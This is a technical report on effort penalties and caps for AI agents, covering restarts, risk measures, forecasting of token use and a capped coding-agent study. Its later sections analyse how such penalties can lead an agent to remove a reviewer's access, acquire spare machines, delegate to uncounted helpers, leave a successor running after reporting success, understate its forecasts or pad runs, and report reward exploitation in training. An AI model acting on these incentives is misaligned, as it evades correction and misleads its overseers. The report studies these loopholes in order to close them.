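$$U(\beta) = v\left[1 - \left(\frac{m}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right] - c\,\mathbb{E}[\min(C, \beta)]$$

Raising the cap slightly affects only the runs that reach it. The derivative is

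$$U'(\beta) = \left(\frac{m}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\alpha v}{\beta} - c\right)$$

In a run that has reached β, one more unit of effort has about an α/β chance of finishing the task, so it adds αv/β of expected value and costs c. The two are equal at

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\alpha v}{c}$$

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for AI agents that use security-testing tools. They had seen a scan run for six hours because one tool had no limit. The scan normally took less than an hour.

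Suppose α is 0.8, the minimum effort is 1 unit, a finished run is worth 100 and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from that value. The best cap is 80 units. With that cap, 97% of runs finish and the mean effort is 8 units, although the mean would be infinite without a cap. The expected net value is 89.

The designer will rarely know α or v exactly, so it matters whether setting the cap too high or too low does more harm. A cap of 800 lets 99.5% of runs finish but raises mean effort to 15, so the expected result falls to 84.5. A cap of 8 lets only 81% finish, and the expected result falls to 77.5. Noumi and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that it is safer to set the cap too high than too low. They add that a cap on each call isn't enough, because a hundred calls that each stay within it can still use a hundred times that amount in total.

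An agent with a mean penalty would stop at the same point without an enforced cap if its forecast is right. It compares the value of one more unit of effort with its cost, as in the derivative, and that value keeps falling as the run gets longer. The mean penalty couldn't make the agent give up on the original retry task because the chance of success stayed at 10%. If the agent doesn't know that chance and starts out considering every probability equally likely, its estimate after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With success worth 20 units, it makes up to 18 attempts and is indifferent about the nineteenth.

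The infinite mean effort therefore comes from planning to continue until the task is finished. The same task can have a plan with low mean effort if the agent is allowed to stop before finishing.

### Restarts

An agent that gives up on a run can also start the task again. With α at 0.8, it does best to restart after about 3 units of effort. Each run then has a 58% chance of finishing before the restart, and the agent needs 3.8 units on average to finish the task. The mean would be infinite if it never restarted. Because the agent always finishes eventually, its expected result is 96.2, compared with 89 for a single run with the best cap.

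Restarts also remove the heavy tail. Each run fails to finish within 3 units with probability 0.42, so the chance that the task is still unfinished falls by a constant factor every 3 units, as in the retry task. The quantile at 10% falls from 18 units to 8, CVaR falls from infinity to 11.6, and even the exponential penalty is finite if θ is below about 0.29.

The search programs can benefit even more. For the 11 × 11 grid, half the runs finish within one backtrack, so restarting after every backtrack takes at most two backtracks on average, compared with at least 500 without restarts. In one of the planning problems Gomes and colleagues studied, only 2% of runs finished within 200 backtracks, while 70% took more than 100,000. Restarting after every 200 backtracks would take at most 200/0.02 = 10,000 on average. Gomes and colleagues report speedups of up to a hundred times. According to *The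 Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), most leading programs for this type of problem now use restarts.

Choosing the best restart time requires the distribution, which the agent usually doesn't have. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that works for any distribution. The agent limits its successive runs to

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

units of effort. After every two runs of one length, it makes one run of twice that length. By the time it has made its first run of 4 units, it has spent 4 units on runs of length 1, 4 on runs of length 2 and 4 on runs of length 4. The schedule divides effort equally between short and long runs, so the agent soon spends a reasonable share of it on runs of roughly the right length, whatever that length is.

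The schedule is moderately slower than the best possible strategy. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the guarantee that if the best strategy with full knowledge of the distribution takes ℓ units on average, the schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. ℓ is roughly the lowest value of Q(q)/q, where Q(q) is the time within which a share q of runs finish. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), on planning robot movements with restarts, notes that no schedule can improve on the ℓ log ℓ bound for every distribution.

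Wörz and Lorenz proved that restarts are useful for a broad class of long-tailed running times. But this result helps an agent only if each restart draws a new running time from the distribution. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) notes that a restarted program needs some randomness or learning, because otherwise it explores the same possibilities again. In its tests, restarts made every search method worse on one type of problem.

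Restarts also don't help if the long runs come from the task and not from bad luck within a run. In the retry task with an unknown chance of success, starting again leaves that chance unchanged. A new session may help a language-model agent that rejected the right approach early, but if the problem is that the software has no documentation, the agent will face the same difficulty again without whatever it had already learned.

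### How the cap affects each penalty

Real agents usually have some upper limit on effort, perhaps a very high one, so their penalties are finite. But with a heavy tail, some penalties depend mainly on where that limit is. The table uses the earlier plan with α = 1.5 and a minimum effort of 1 unit, and counts a run that reaches the limit as taking exactly that much effort.

| Penalty | Cap at 100 | Cap at 1,000 | Cap at 10,000 | No cap |
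|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Quantile, t = 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| CVaR, t = 10% | 11.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Variance, κ = 0.1 | 5.7 | 14.4 | 41.8 | Infinite |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 33 | 897 | 9,862 | Infinite |
| Worst case | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Infinite |

Only one run in a million reaches the cap of 10,000, yet the exponential penalty is almost as high as if every run did. At that cap it is effectively a worst-case penalty, and an agent would accept almost any amount of ordinary effort to avoid the plan. The variance penalty grows roughly with the square root of the cap. With either penalty, an operator could change which plan the agent chooses by raising a limit that runs hardly ever reach.

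Changing the cap barely affects the mean and CVaR here, but it affects them much more if α is below 1. With α at 0.8, raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 raises the mean from 8.6 units to 27.5. A designer who expects tails this heavy should choose the cap before comparing plans, because the comparison depends on it.

The quantile is the only measure in the table that stays the same whatever the cap is, because it doesn't depend on how long the longest runs are. A plan with an α of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.26 units also has a quantile of 4.6 at 10%, but its mean is infinite without a cap. An agent with a quantile penalty would be indifferent between the two plans.

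With very heavy tails, the quantile also fails to credit diversification, which means spreading work over several independent runs so that good and bad luck partly cancel out. Suppose α is 0.5, within the range that Gomes and colleagues found, and the minimum is 1 unit. One run has a quantile of 100 at 10%. For two independent runs, the chance that their total exceeds x is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{x-1}}{x}$$

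so the quantile of the total is 399, about twice the 200 obtained by adding the separate quantiles. Judged by this measure, two independent runs are riskier than one run with its effort doubled.

The earlier example of three risky plans had a similar result, but only because the quantile missed a bad outcome that was too rare to affect it. Here the extra risk is real, because when α is below 1, the longest run accounts for much of the total and each additional run is another chance of an enormous one. At α = 0.5, the typical total grows with the square of the number of runs, so a hundred tasks typically take about 10,000 times as much effort as one. When CVaR is finite, its value for a group of tasks is never more than the sum of the tasks' separate CVaRs, but for these tasks it is infinite. An operator can rely on luck averaging out over many runs only after adding a cap or restarts.

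## Forecasting the distribution of effort before a task

In the worked examples, the agent knows each plan's effort distribution exactly. A real agent has to estimate it, and every penalty is calculated from that estimate. The estimates are often poor, and the errors affect some penalties much more than others.

### How much effort varies

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. On average, the largest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. In the most extreme case, it used 30 times as many.

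In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a newer model 15 times on each of 180 combinations of task, wording and thinking effort. Typically, about two thirds of the repeats cost within a factor of 1.34 of their average. If costs were lognormal with that spread, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the average Bai and colleagues found, but a thirtyfold difference would almost never occur. Extreme runs may therefore be hard to predict from ordinary ones.

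Agents that design hardware show a similar skew. Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis*, report a median of 5.82 million tokens per run and a mean of 7.67 million. One run in ten used more than 13.39 million, and the largest used 45.33 million. (These runs covered different designs and different numbers of agents, so some of the spread was probably foreseeable.)

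People's judgements of difficulty are only a rough guide to token use. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, 11% of the problems that experts expected to take a programmer over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated under 15 minutes. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. Even after the work was done, records of it, such as the number and size of code changes, explained only 13% of the week-to-week variation in an engineer's token use.

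### What agents predict about themselves

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to predict its own token use. The model could inspect the code and run preliminary commands before estimating the tokens for each stage of the work. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after the best linear correction, forecasts with that correlation would account for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. All eight models tended to predict too few tokens.

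Forecasting takes effort too. Sonnet 4.5 spent about 32% as much on a forecast as on the task, so forecasting three plans separately would take almost as much effort as carrying one out. Two older Sonnet models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much, and its forecasts still correlated moderately with actual effort.

Models tend to overestimate clock time, though they underestimate tokens. *AgentTime* (2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks and found that 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found estimates four to seven times too long. A designer who applies the same upward correction to time forecasts as to token forecasts could therefore make the time forecasts less accurate.

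A consistent error does little harm to the choice between plans that all finish the task. If the agent predicts half the true effort for every plan, the mean, quantile, CVaR and worst-case penalties all halve and the ranking stays the same. With a variance or exponential penalty, halving every forecast changes the ranking just as halving κ or θ would, so the agent becomes less cautious. Any consistent underestimate also makes the agent too willing to start or continue a task.

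The measured errors aren't consistent. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, predictions of input tokens stayed low even when actual use rose into the millions, so the underestimates were largest for the tasks that used the most tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. On pairs where how hard a task looked wasn't a reliable guide to how long it would take, the models did no better than chance.

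### Revising the forecast during the run

An agent learns more about a task as it works. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use this information. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model for lower and upper bounds on the effort remaining, or for a statement that success had become impossible. Because forecasting was a separate stage, its effort didn't count towards the task.

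Five models estimated their remaining effort in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, question answering by web-style search, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining effort more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, the share of predicted intervals that contained the true value ranged from zero to about 50%.

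Training helped, but not reliably. A small model's intervals on Sokoban contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after it. After the same kind of training, the figure was 57% on the search task and 78.5% on warehouse costs. Training on much wider intervals raised the Sokoban figure above 90%, but the midpoints were then typically off by 170%. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their score, so a designer would probably have to retrain the forecaster for each kind of work.

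After 60% of the budget had been used, the models still predicted success in more than 70% of the runs that later failed. Even so, stopping a run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, use a separate forecaster instead of asking the agent. It consists of decision-tree models trained on past runs, and takes about 33 milliseconds of computation per run. It also allows for the model rereading the conversation at every call, which makes token use harder to predict. If stage A adds g tokens to the conversation and stage B makes n calls, A adds

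$$n \times g$$

tokens to the effort of B. A 10,000-token file that an agent opens with 25 calls still to go therefore adds 250,000 tokens to the total. A small error in either number can become a large error in predicted effort.

Ouyang and colleagues compared this forecaster with four others on 240 tasks and six models. Before the task started, its average error was about 2% larger than that of the best alternative in each comparison. Once the agent had completed some calls, its error was about 28% smaller. Before the start, its 90% intervals contained the true total 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agents' own intervals, but were about twice as wide as the agents'. After the agent had begun work, the forecaster's intervals contained the true total 91% of the time and were half as wide as before.

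The agent chooses its first plan before it has any of this evidence, so better updating mostly helps with re-planning and stopping. In a replay of recorded runs, stopping rules that used the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay didn't check whether those runs had solved their tasks.

A designer can also get early evidence from a short trial. Smékal used results from four tasks to predict the cost of a fifth under different wordings and levels of thinking effort. The typical error was 161% without a trial run, 36% after one and 25% after ten. To cover the average cost in 90% of settings, the designer would still need to multiply the prediction by 1.9 after one trial and by 1.7 after ten. Most of the reduction in error comes from the first run, which shows the general level of effort but not the tail.

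### Why tails are harder to estimate than means

An estimate of the mean from 100 trial runs averages all 100. An estimate of CVaR uses all the runs to find the quantile, but then averages only the ten longest at t = 10%, and uses only the longest one at t = 1%.

Suppose the agent has tried the risky plan 100 times. The expected number of runs that took 60 units is five, and about three quarters of such samples contain between three and seven. Each of these runs adds 0.55 units to the estimated mean and 5.5 to the estimated CVaR. The table assumes that the agent knows the steady and mixed plans exactly.

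| Penalty on the risky plan | True value | Estimate with 3 bad runs | Estimate with 7 bad runs | Plan the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.75 | 6.65 | 8.85 | Risky with 3, mixed with 7 |
| Quantile, t = 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 | Risky |
| Variance, κ = 0.1 | 22.1 | 15.5 | 28.5 | Mixed |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 30.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 | Mixed |
| CVaR, t = 10% | 32.5 | 21.5 | 43.5 | Steady |
| Worst case | 60 | 60 | 60 | Steady |

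CVaR has the largest error in the table, but the error doesn't change the agent's choice, because even the lower estimate is far above the steady plan's 10 units. The error in the mean is much smaller but changes the choice, because the risky and mixed plans have nearly the same mean. A designer should compare the error in a penalty with the differences between plans rather than with the penalty itself.

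With few trials, the cautious penalties can fail completely. In 36% of 20-run samples, the risky plan has no bad run. Its estimated mean, CVaR and maximum are then all 5 units, its estimated variance is zero, and the agent picks it under every penalty in the table.

Another problem with the exponential penalty is that several standard estimators significantly underestimate it, as *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) shows. With 20 trials of the risky plan, the estimate at θ = 0.1 averages 23.6 units, well below the true value of 30.8. Samples without a bad run reduce the estimate by far more than samples with extra bad runs increase it. The estimated CVaR averages 29.9, slightly below its true value of 32.5, while the estimated mean is correct on average.

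### How many runs are enough

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, work out how fast the error shrinks. If the tail is light, the chance that an estimate from n runs is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$6\exp\left(-\frac{k\,n\,t^2\varepsilon^2}{2(\sigma^2+v^2)}\right)$$

as long as ε isn't too large. Here v is the quantile, σ describes the spread of effort and k is a constant that depends on the distribution. To halve the error with the same confidence, the designer needs four times as many runs. Halving t at the same ε also takes at least four times as many.

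For heavy tails, they assume that the mean of C to the power p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2. The bound is then

$$8\exp\left(-k\,n\,(t\varepsilon)^{p/(p-1)}\right)$$

With p at 2, halving the error still takes four times as many runs, but it takes eight times as many with p at 1.5 and 64 times as many with p at 1.2. For a Pareto distribution, p has to be below α, so if α is 1 or less there is no bound, and CVaR itself is infinite. Because k is usually unknown, we can use these formulas to work out how quickly the required number of runs grows, but not the number itself.

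The heavy-tailed bound also needs a modified estimate that ignores extremely long runs, especially early in the sample, so that one such run doesn't dominate the result. To decide which runs count as extreme, the designer has to know an upper limit on the mean of C to the power p, which requires already knowing something about the tail.

For a Pareto plan, the worst tenth of runs follow another Pareto distribution with the same exponent. The proportional error in CVaR from 1,000 runs is therefore roughly the same as that in the mean from 100. The quantile is easier to estimate, and according to *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), its error bounds need no assumption about how heavy the tail is. For the earlier plan with α = 1.5, 100 runs give a 10% quantile of 4.6 units with a typical error of about 0.9.

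When the sample contains too few long runs, statisticians often fit a standard tail curve to the runs above some threshold and calculate CVaR from the curve. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) explains why that threshold is hard to choose. A threshold set too low may produce a curve that doesn't match the true tail, but a higher one leaves fewer runs to fit. Extrapolation also can't reveal a kind of failure that didn't occur in any of the trial runs.

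### Picking the plan that looks best

An agent that compares many estimates and picks the lowest will tend to pick a plan whose effort it has underestimated. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality. For plans with estimated penalties $\hat\rho_1, \hat\rho_2, \ldots$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat\rho_i\right] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\rho_i\right]$$

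so the lowest estimate is too low on average even if each separate estimate is right on average.

Suppose an agent with a CVaR penalty can choose between the steady plan and ten different plans with the risky plan's distribution. It should pick the steady plan, because the others each have a CVaR of 32.5. But if it has tried each of the ten plans 20 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one has had no high-effort runs. The agent estimates that plan's CVaR as 5 and chooses it. With only one risky plan, it would make this mistake 36% of the time.

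With 100 runs of each plan, the agent makes the mistake less often, only about 6% of the time. The lowest of the ten estimated CVaRs still averages about 16 units, half the true value, while the lowest estimated mean averages 6.1 units, compared with a true 7.75. Selecting the lowest estimate therefore understates both measures, but it understates CVaR by about ten times as many units.

An agent that generates its own plans can compare thousands, so a CVaR penalty may lead it to choose plans whose tail effort it has most underestimated. To guard against this, it can make fresh trial runs of the chosen plan, because the runs that led to the choice no longer give a fair estimate. It can also penalise a cautious upper estimate. After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad runs is still 14%. If a cap limits every run to 60 units, the plan's CVaR could then be as high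 as 60, so the agent keeps to the steady plan. It would need about 330 clean runs in a row to bring that upper estimate below 10. The calculation requires the cap, because clean runs don't show how long a bad one would be.

The agent can also use its trials more efficiently by giving more of them to the strongest plans. Prashanth and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every remaining plan equally often, drops the one with the highest estimated CVaR, and repeats until one plan remains. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025) finds that, for very small tail fractions, comparing the estimated heaviness of each option's tail identifies the best option more reliably than comparing the risk measures directly.

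### When the agent gains from a low forecast

The models tested by Bai and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues were simply asked for estimates, so their optimism was probably not strategic. But an agent that is penalised for the effort it reports in advance can lower the penalty by reporting less, without changing its plan. Leaving out a rare bad outcome is particularly hard to detect, because an agent that claims the risky plan always takes 5 units will be right 19 times out of 20.

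The simplest remedy is to penalise actual effort. For a mean penalty, the designer subtracts λC after the run and ignores the forecast. For CVaR, the designer can use the booking formula: the agent states its booking before the run and receives the penalty afterwards. With t at 1%, each unit beyond the booking adds 100 to the penalty. An agent that follows the risky plan and books 60 units receives a penalty of 60. If it hides the bad outcome and books 5, its average penalty is 280. Because the penalty comes after the run, it can shape an agent's behaviour in training or over repeated tasks, but it can't correct a false forecast before a single important run.

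The booking bill is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it really expects. The score used by Lin and colleagues lacks this property. It gives an interval no credit if it misses the true remaining effort, and less credit the wider it is relative to that effort. For the risky plan, the forecast "exactly 5 units" earns an average of 0.95 out of 1, while an interval from 5 to 60 earns about 0.004. A model trained only on this score would learn to leave the tail out of its forecasts. Lin and colleagues' attempts to train a model by reinforcement learning alone collapsed, with the model either labelling every task impossible or exploiting the reward with answers in an invalid format.

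Proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecaster can't influence the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. But an agent can influence its own effort. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it can forecast 12 units for the mixed plan and pad every short run to 12. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs rules that avoid it for yes-or-no forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the forecaster's influence is limited, suitable rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true, but only when there are two possible outcomes. The booking bill doesn't reward padding,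 because extra effort never reduces the bill.

Forecasters may also care about the decisions their forecasts inform. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies scoring rules for such cases. In its example of a hiring committee, a member's estimate of whether a candidate would accept can affect who gets an offer. Similarly, when an agent wants permission to start a task, its effort forecast can affect whether it gets that permission.

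An outside forecaster such as TokenCast has no stake in the plan, but the agent may still be able to influence its forecasts. One of TokenCast's most informative inputs after each call is the number of items left on the agent's to-do list. If the forecast determined the penalty, the agent could lower the penalty by writing a shorter list. An outside forecaster also needs training on similar tasks. On a new type of task, TokenCast's error in predicting the remaining effort was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, the ratio fell to 0.85.

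### Calibrated intervals

A designer can also correct forecasts without knowing why they are wrong. In conformal prediction, the designer compares old forecasts with actual effort and widens new forecasts by the margin that would have covered, say, 90% of the old cases. If actual effort stayed below twice the forecast in 90% of past runs, the designer doubles each new forecast to get an upper limit. This works for any forecaster and any shape of tail, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But the limit is a quantile, so it doesn't restrict how far the other 10% of runs exceed it.

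The 90% is also only an average over all cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far lower for cases selected because of their forecasts. An agent makes this kind of selection when it picks the plan with the lowest upper limit. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a method that restores the stated coverage for the selected case. The method works for several common selection rules, including taking the top few candidates, but the designer has to know the rule and apply it to the old cases too.

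The old cases may be unrepresentative, because an agent normally observes the actual effort only for plans it chose. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that when outcomes are visible only for selected cases, a range of CVaR values fits the same data. A cautious designer can base the penalty on the highest value in that range. The agent can narrow the range by occasionally running a plan it would otherwise reject, and the paper ranks these extra observations by how much uncertainty they remove relative to the resources needed to collect them.

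## Do risk-averse penalties make agents prefer predictable, bounded plans?

Some designers will want a risk-averse effort penalty to do more than protect a budget. They will hope that it makes the agent prefer predictable, limited plans, and that such an agent will also be safer. That hope depends on three premises:

- A risk-averse penalty ranks plans higher when their effort varies less.
- Plans with predictable effort have only modest effects on the world.
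- The agent has no other, less welcome way to make its effort more predictable.

### Does the penalty favour less variable plans?

Risk-averse penalties often make agents prefer predictable, bounded plans, but there are exceptions. A quantile penalty can favour a risky plan if its bad runs are too rare to affect the quantile. A variance penalty can reward padding, where an agent adds unnecessary effort to its shorter runs so that effort varies less. Some agents also renew their effort limits each time they re-plan, so their total effort can exceed the original limit.

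Even where the premise holds, risk aversion may add little to a mean penalty. Suppose every plan's effort has the same distribution apart from its scale, so that C = mX, where m is the plan's mean and X is the same random quantity for all of them. The mean, quantile, CVaR and worst case are then all proportional to m. The variance penalty is

$$m + \kappa\, m^2\, \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

which also rises with m. Every penalty therefore ranks the plans in the same order, from the lowest mean to the highest.

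Coding agents may be close to this case. In Smékal's repeated runs, the spread of a setting's dollar cost was almost proportional to its average, with about 2.1 times the spread at twice the average cost. Shortening a full task description to a brief user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, but no wording change measurably altered the spread relative to the average. Smékal suggests that the only way to make an agent's spending more predictable is to reduce it. Bai and colleagues likewise found that the most expensive coding problems varied most between runs.

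These settings differed only in the task description and in how much the model could think, unlike the steady and risky plans, which are different plans with different risks. But if most of an agent's real options differ mainly in scale, a mean penalty will already favour the predictable ones.

### Are plans with predictable effort modest?

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shut an intruder out of its computer network. Tracing the stolen accounts takes between 5 and 60 units of effort, depending on what the agent finds. Cancelling every employee's password always takes 2 units and is certain to keep the intruder out. Every effort penalty favours cancelling the passwords, even though doctors then can't open their patients' records.

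Predictable effort doesn't imply predictable results either. Buying a lottery ticket takes two minutes whether or not it wins. Installing an untested update may take one command every time, but its effect on the system is unknown.

Careful plans can also take a very unpredictable amount of effort. If the agent asks each hospital department before it cancels any passwords, its running time depends on how quickly people answer and what they object to. A risk-averse penalty on clock time penalises this plan both for taking longer on average and for sometimes taking much longer.

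The premise is partly true. Many drastic projects need large amounts of energy, material or computation, and a low limit on total effort would rule them out if the measure counted everything. Predictable plans are also likely to be familiar. If the penalty uses a cautious upper estimate of effort, a plan needs a long record of past runs to score well, and people have probably had time to notice its side effects. But this protects only against effects that also occurred in the earlier runs. For example, cancelling all passwords may be dangerous in a hospital even if it is routine in a small office.

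Arbital makes a similar point about mild optimisation in general. An agent that isn't trying very hard could still come across an easy solution that fills galaxies with pink cars.

### Other ways to make effort predictable

An agent can choose a less variable plan, or keep a variable plan and remove whatever makes it vary. People are often a source of that variation, because they interrupt, change their minds and reject finished work.

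Suppose the risky plan's bad runs happen because a reviewer rejects the work in one run out of twenty and the agent has to do much more work. If the agent could prevent rejection, perhaps by removing the reviewer's access, the plan would always take 5 units. The table shows the most effort an agent would put in to prevent rejection if it had to finish the task and had no other plan. Each figure is the risky plan's penalty minus 5.

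| Penalty | Most effort spent on preventing the rejection |
|---|---|
| Quantile, t = 10% | 0 |
| Mean | 2.75 |
| Mean and CVaR mixed, w = 0.25 | 8.9 |
| Variance, κ = 0.1 | 17.1 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 25.8 |
| CVaR, t = 10% | 27.5 |
| Worst case | 55 |

An agent with a CVaR penalty would put ten times as much effort into avoiding the reviewer as one with a mean penalty. A designer who chose CVaR to make the agent more cautious would instead give it a stronger incentive to escape correction.

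A predictable alternative weakens this incentive. If the agent can also choose the steady plan, which the reviewer doesn't affect, none of the penalties in the table would lead it to spend more than 5 units on preventing the rejection, because above that the steady plan is better.

Holding reserves is another way to reduce variation. An agent that must finish on time can keep spare machines, extra copies of data and unspent money. Suppose effort means clock time, and the agent runs several copies of the risky plan at once and uses the first result. If the copies go wrong independently, the task takes 60 units only when all of them do. CVaR at 10% falls from 32.5 units with one copy to 6.4 with two and 5.07 with three. Each further copy lowers it slightly more, so the agent has a reason to acquire as many machines as it can.

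The incentive changes if effort means total computation and the agent stops the other copies as soon as one finishes. Two copies then have a CVaR of 12.75 units and three have 15.2, so the agent has no reason to use more than two. It would still prefer the steady plan, at 10 units, if it were available.

The agent can also pass the variable part of the work to someone whose effort the designer doesn't count. If it makes one call to an outside helper, its own effort may be 1 unit every time, while the helper uses anywhere from 5 to 60 units. The agent could also ask the user a long series of questions, which takes few tokens but a lot of the user's time. Both methods improve the agent's score without reducing total effort.

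A very capable agent's helper could be dangerous. Arbital gives the example of a highly intelligent person who is too lazy to do a job and instead builds an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work, because that is easier. Building it may take limited effort, so the first agent's effort would measure as low even though nothing limits the new system's effort.

Finally, doing nothing always takes zero effort. If finishing a task is worth 20 units and only the risky plan is available, an agent with a mean penalty scores 12.25 and starts work. An agent with a CVaR penalty at 10% would score −12.5, less than the 0 it gets for doing nothing, so it refuses. Refusal is often safe, but it can do harm if the agent is halfway through moving a database or is responsible for keeping a machine running.

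Frequent refusals also pressure the designer to weaken the penalty. To make the CVaR agent accept the risky plan, the designer would have to lower λ from 1 to about 0.6. That change would also raise the agent's initial limit in the retry task from 7 attempts to 12.

### Closing the loopholes

Counting clock time makes delegation less useful but doesn't discourage the agent from running extra copies, so the designer also has to count total computation. The clock must keep running after the agent declares the task finished, because otherwise the agent could start a successor, report success and leave the successor working. A safer rule is to count time and computation until everything the agent started has stopped.

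The effort penalty should also cover preparation, including work done before the task begins. This is hard because preparation often serves many tasks. If the designer assigns the whole penalty for a spare machine to the first task, the agent may never make worthwhile preparations. If the designer instead divides it among expected future tasks, the agent gains by exaggerating how many there will be.

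Even if the penalty counts effort perfectly, the agent can gain by removing the reviewer's access. If doing so takes 1 unit of effort, an agent with a CVaR penalty gains up to 27.5 units from it, and one with a mean penalty gains 2.75. The designer could exclude any effort caused by people's interventions, much as UK AISI's working time excludes waits for approval. But the agent would then benefit from a rejection late in a long run, because it could continue working without any further penalty.

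An effort penalty therefore also needs a limit on side effects, and that limit has to count the loss of people's ability to correct the agent. Arbital recommends combining mild optimisation with low impact and a small, achievable goal, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. A limit on impact can rule out an easy but drastic plan, and an agent that optimises mildly is less likely to search for a flaw in the impact measure. On Arbital's account, building a helper could count as a mild action only if the helper were equally mild.

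A fixed limit on side effects is safer here than a penalty for them. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 units for removing the reviewer's access, an agent with a mean penalty keeps the access in place, but an agent with a CVaR penalty still removes it, because its total penalty is 11 units for removing the access and 27.5 for keeping it. The more an effort penalty magnifies rare overruns, the larger the penalty for every side effect has to be.

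A penalty that includes the effort of planning may offer some extra protection, because an agent that examines fewer plans is less likely to find a loophole. Suppose the values of the plans it examines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each examination costs c. If its best plan so far has value u, one more examination is expected to add

$$\int_u^1 (x-u)\,dx = \frac{(1-u)^2}{2}$$

The agent stops when this is less than c, which happens when u is above 1 − √(2c). With c at 0.02, it accepts the first plan worth more than 0.8, after examining five on average. With c at 0.0002, it needs a plan worth more than 0.98 and examines about fifty. If one plan in a thousand exploits a very valuable loophole that the agent isn't expecting, the agent will choose such a plan about 0.5% of the time when c is 0.02 and 5% when c is 0.0002.

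The protection is weaker over many tasks. If the agent needs to find the loophole only once, for instance because it then leaves a helper running whose effort isn't counted, a 0.5% chance of finding it on each task becomes about a 92% chance over 500 tasks. An agent that already suspects there is a loophole would also search for longer.

### What happened when researchers capped a coding agent

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows what a hard limit on effort does in practice, using 5,835 runs of two open models, which anyone can download. In each run, the agent received a faulty program and had up to ten turns to fix it. Each turn, it submitted a complete replacement and learned only how many hidden tests the replacement passed.

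The main comparison used 136 tasks and the larger model, with four runs per task in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents received a sentence stating this budget. Others received a placebo sentence saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations, to test whether any added sentence would have the same effect.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task | Outcome variance |
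|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | 0.035 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | 0.039 |
| Cap enforced, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 0.059 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 0.050 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 0.057 |

Enforcing the cap without a sentence lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and tokens per solved task by a factor of about twelve. It saved about 9,460 tokens per run, so it was worthwhile if solving a task was worth less than roughly 47,000 tokens. Most of the saving came from cutting very long runs short. A quarter of the uncapped runs reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must account for most of the tokens used without the cap.

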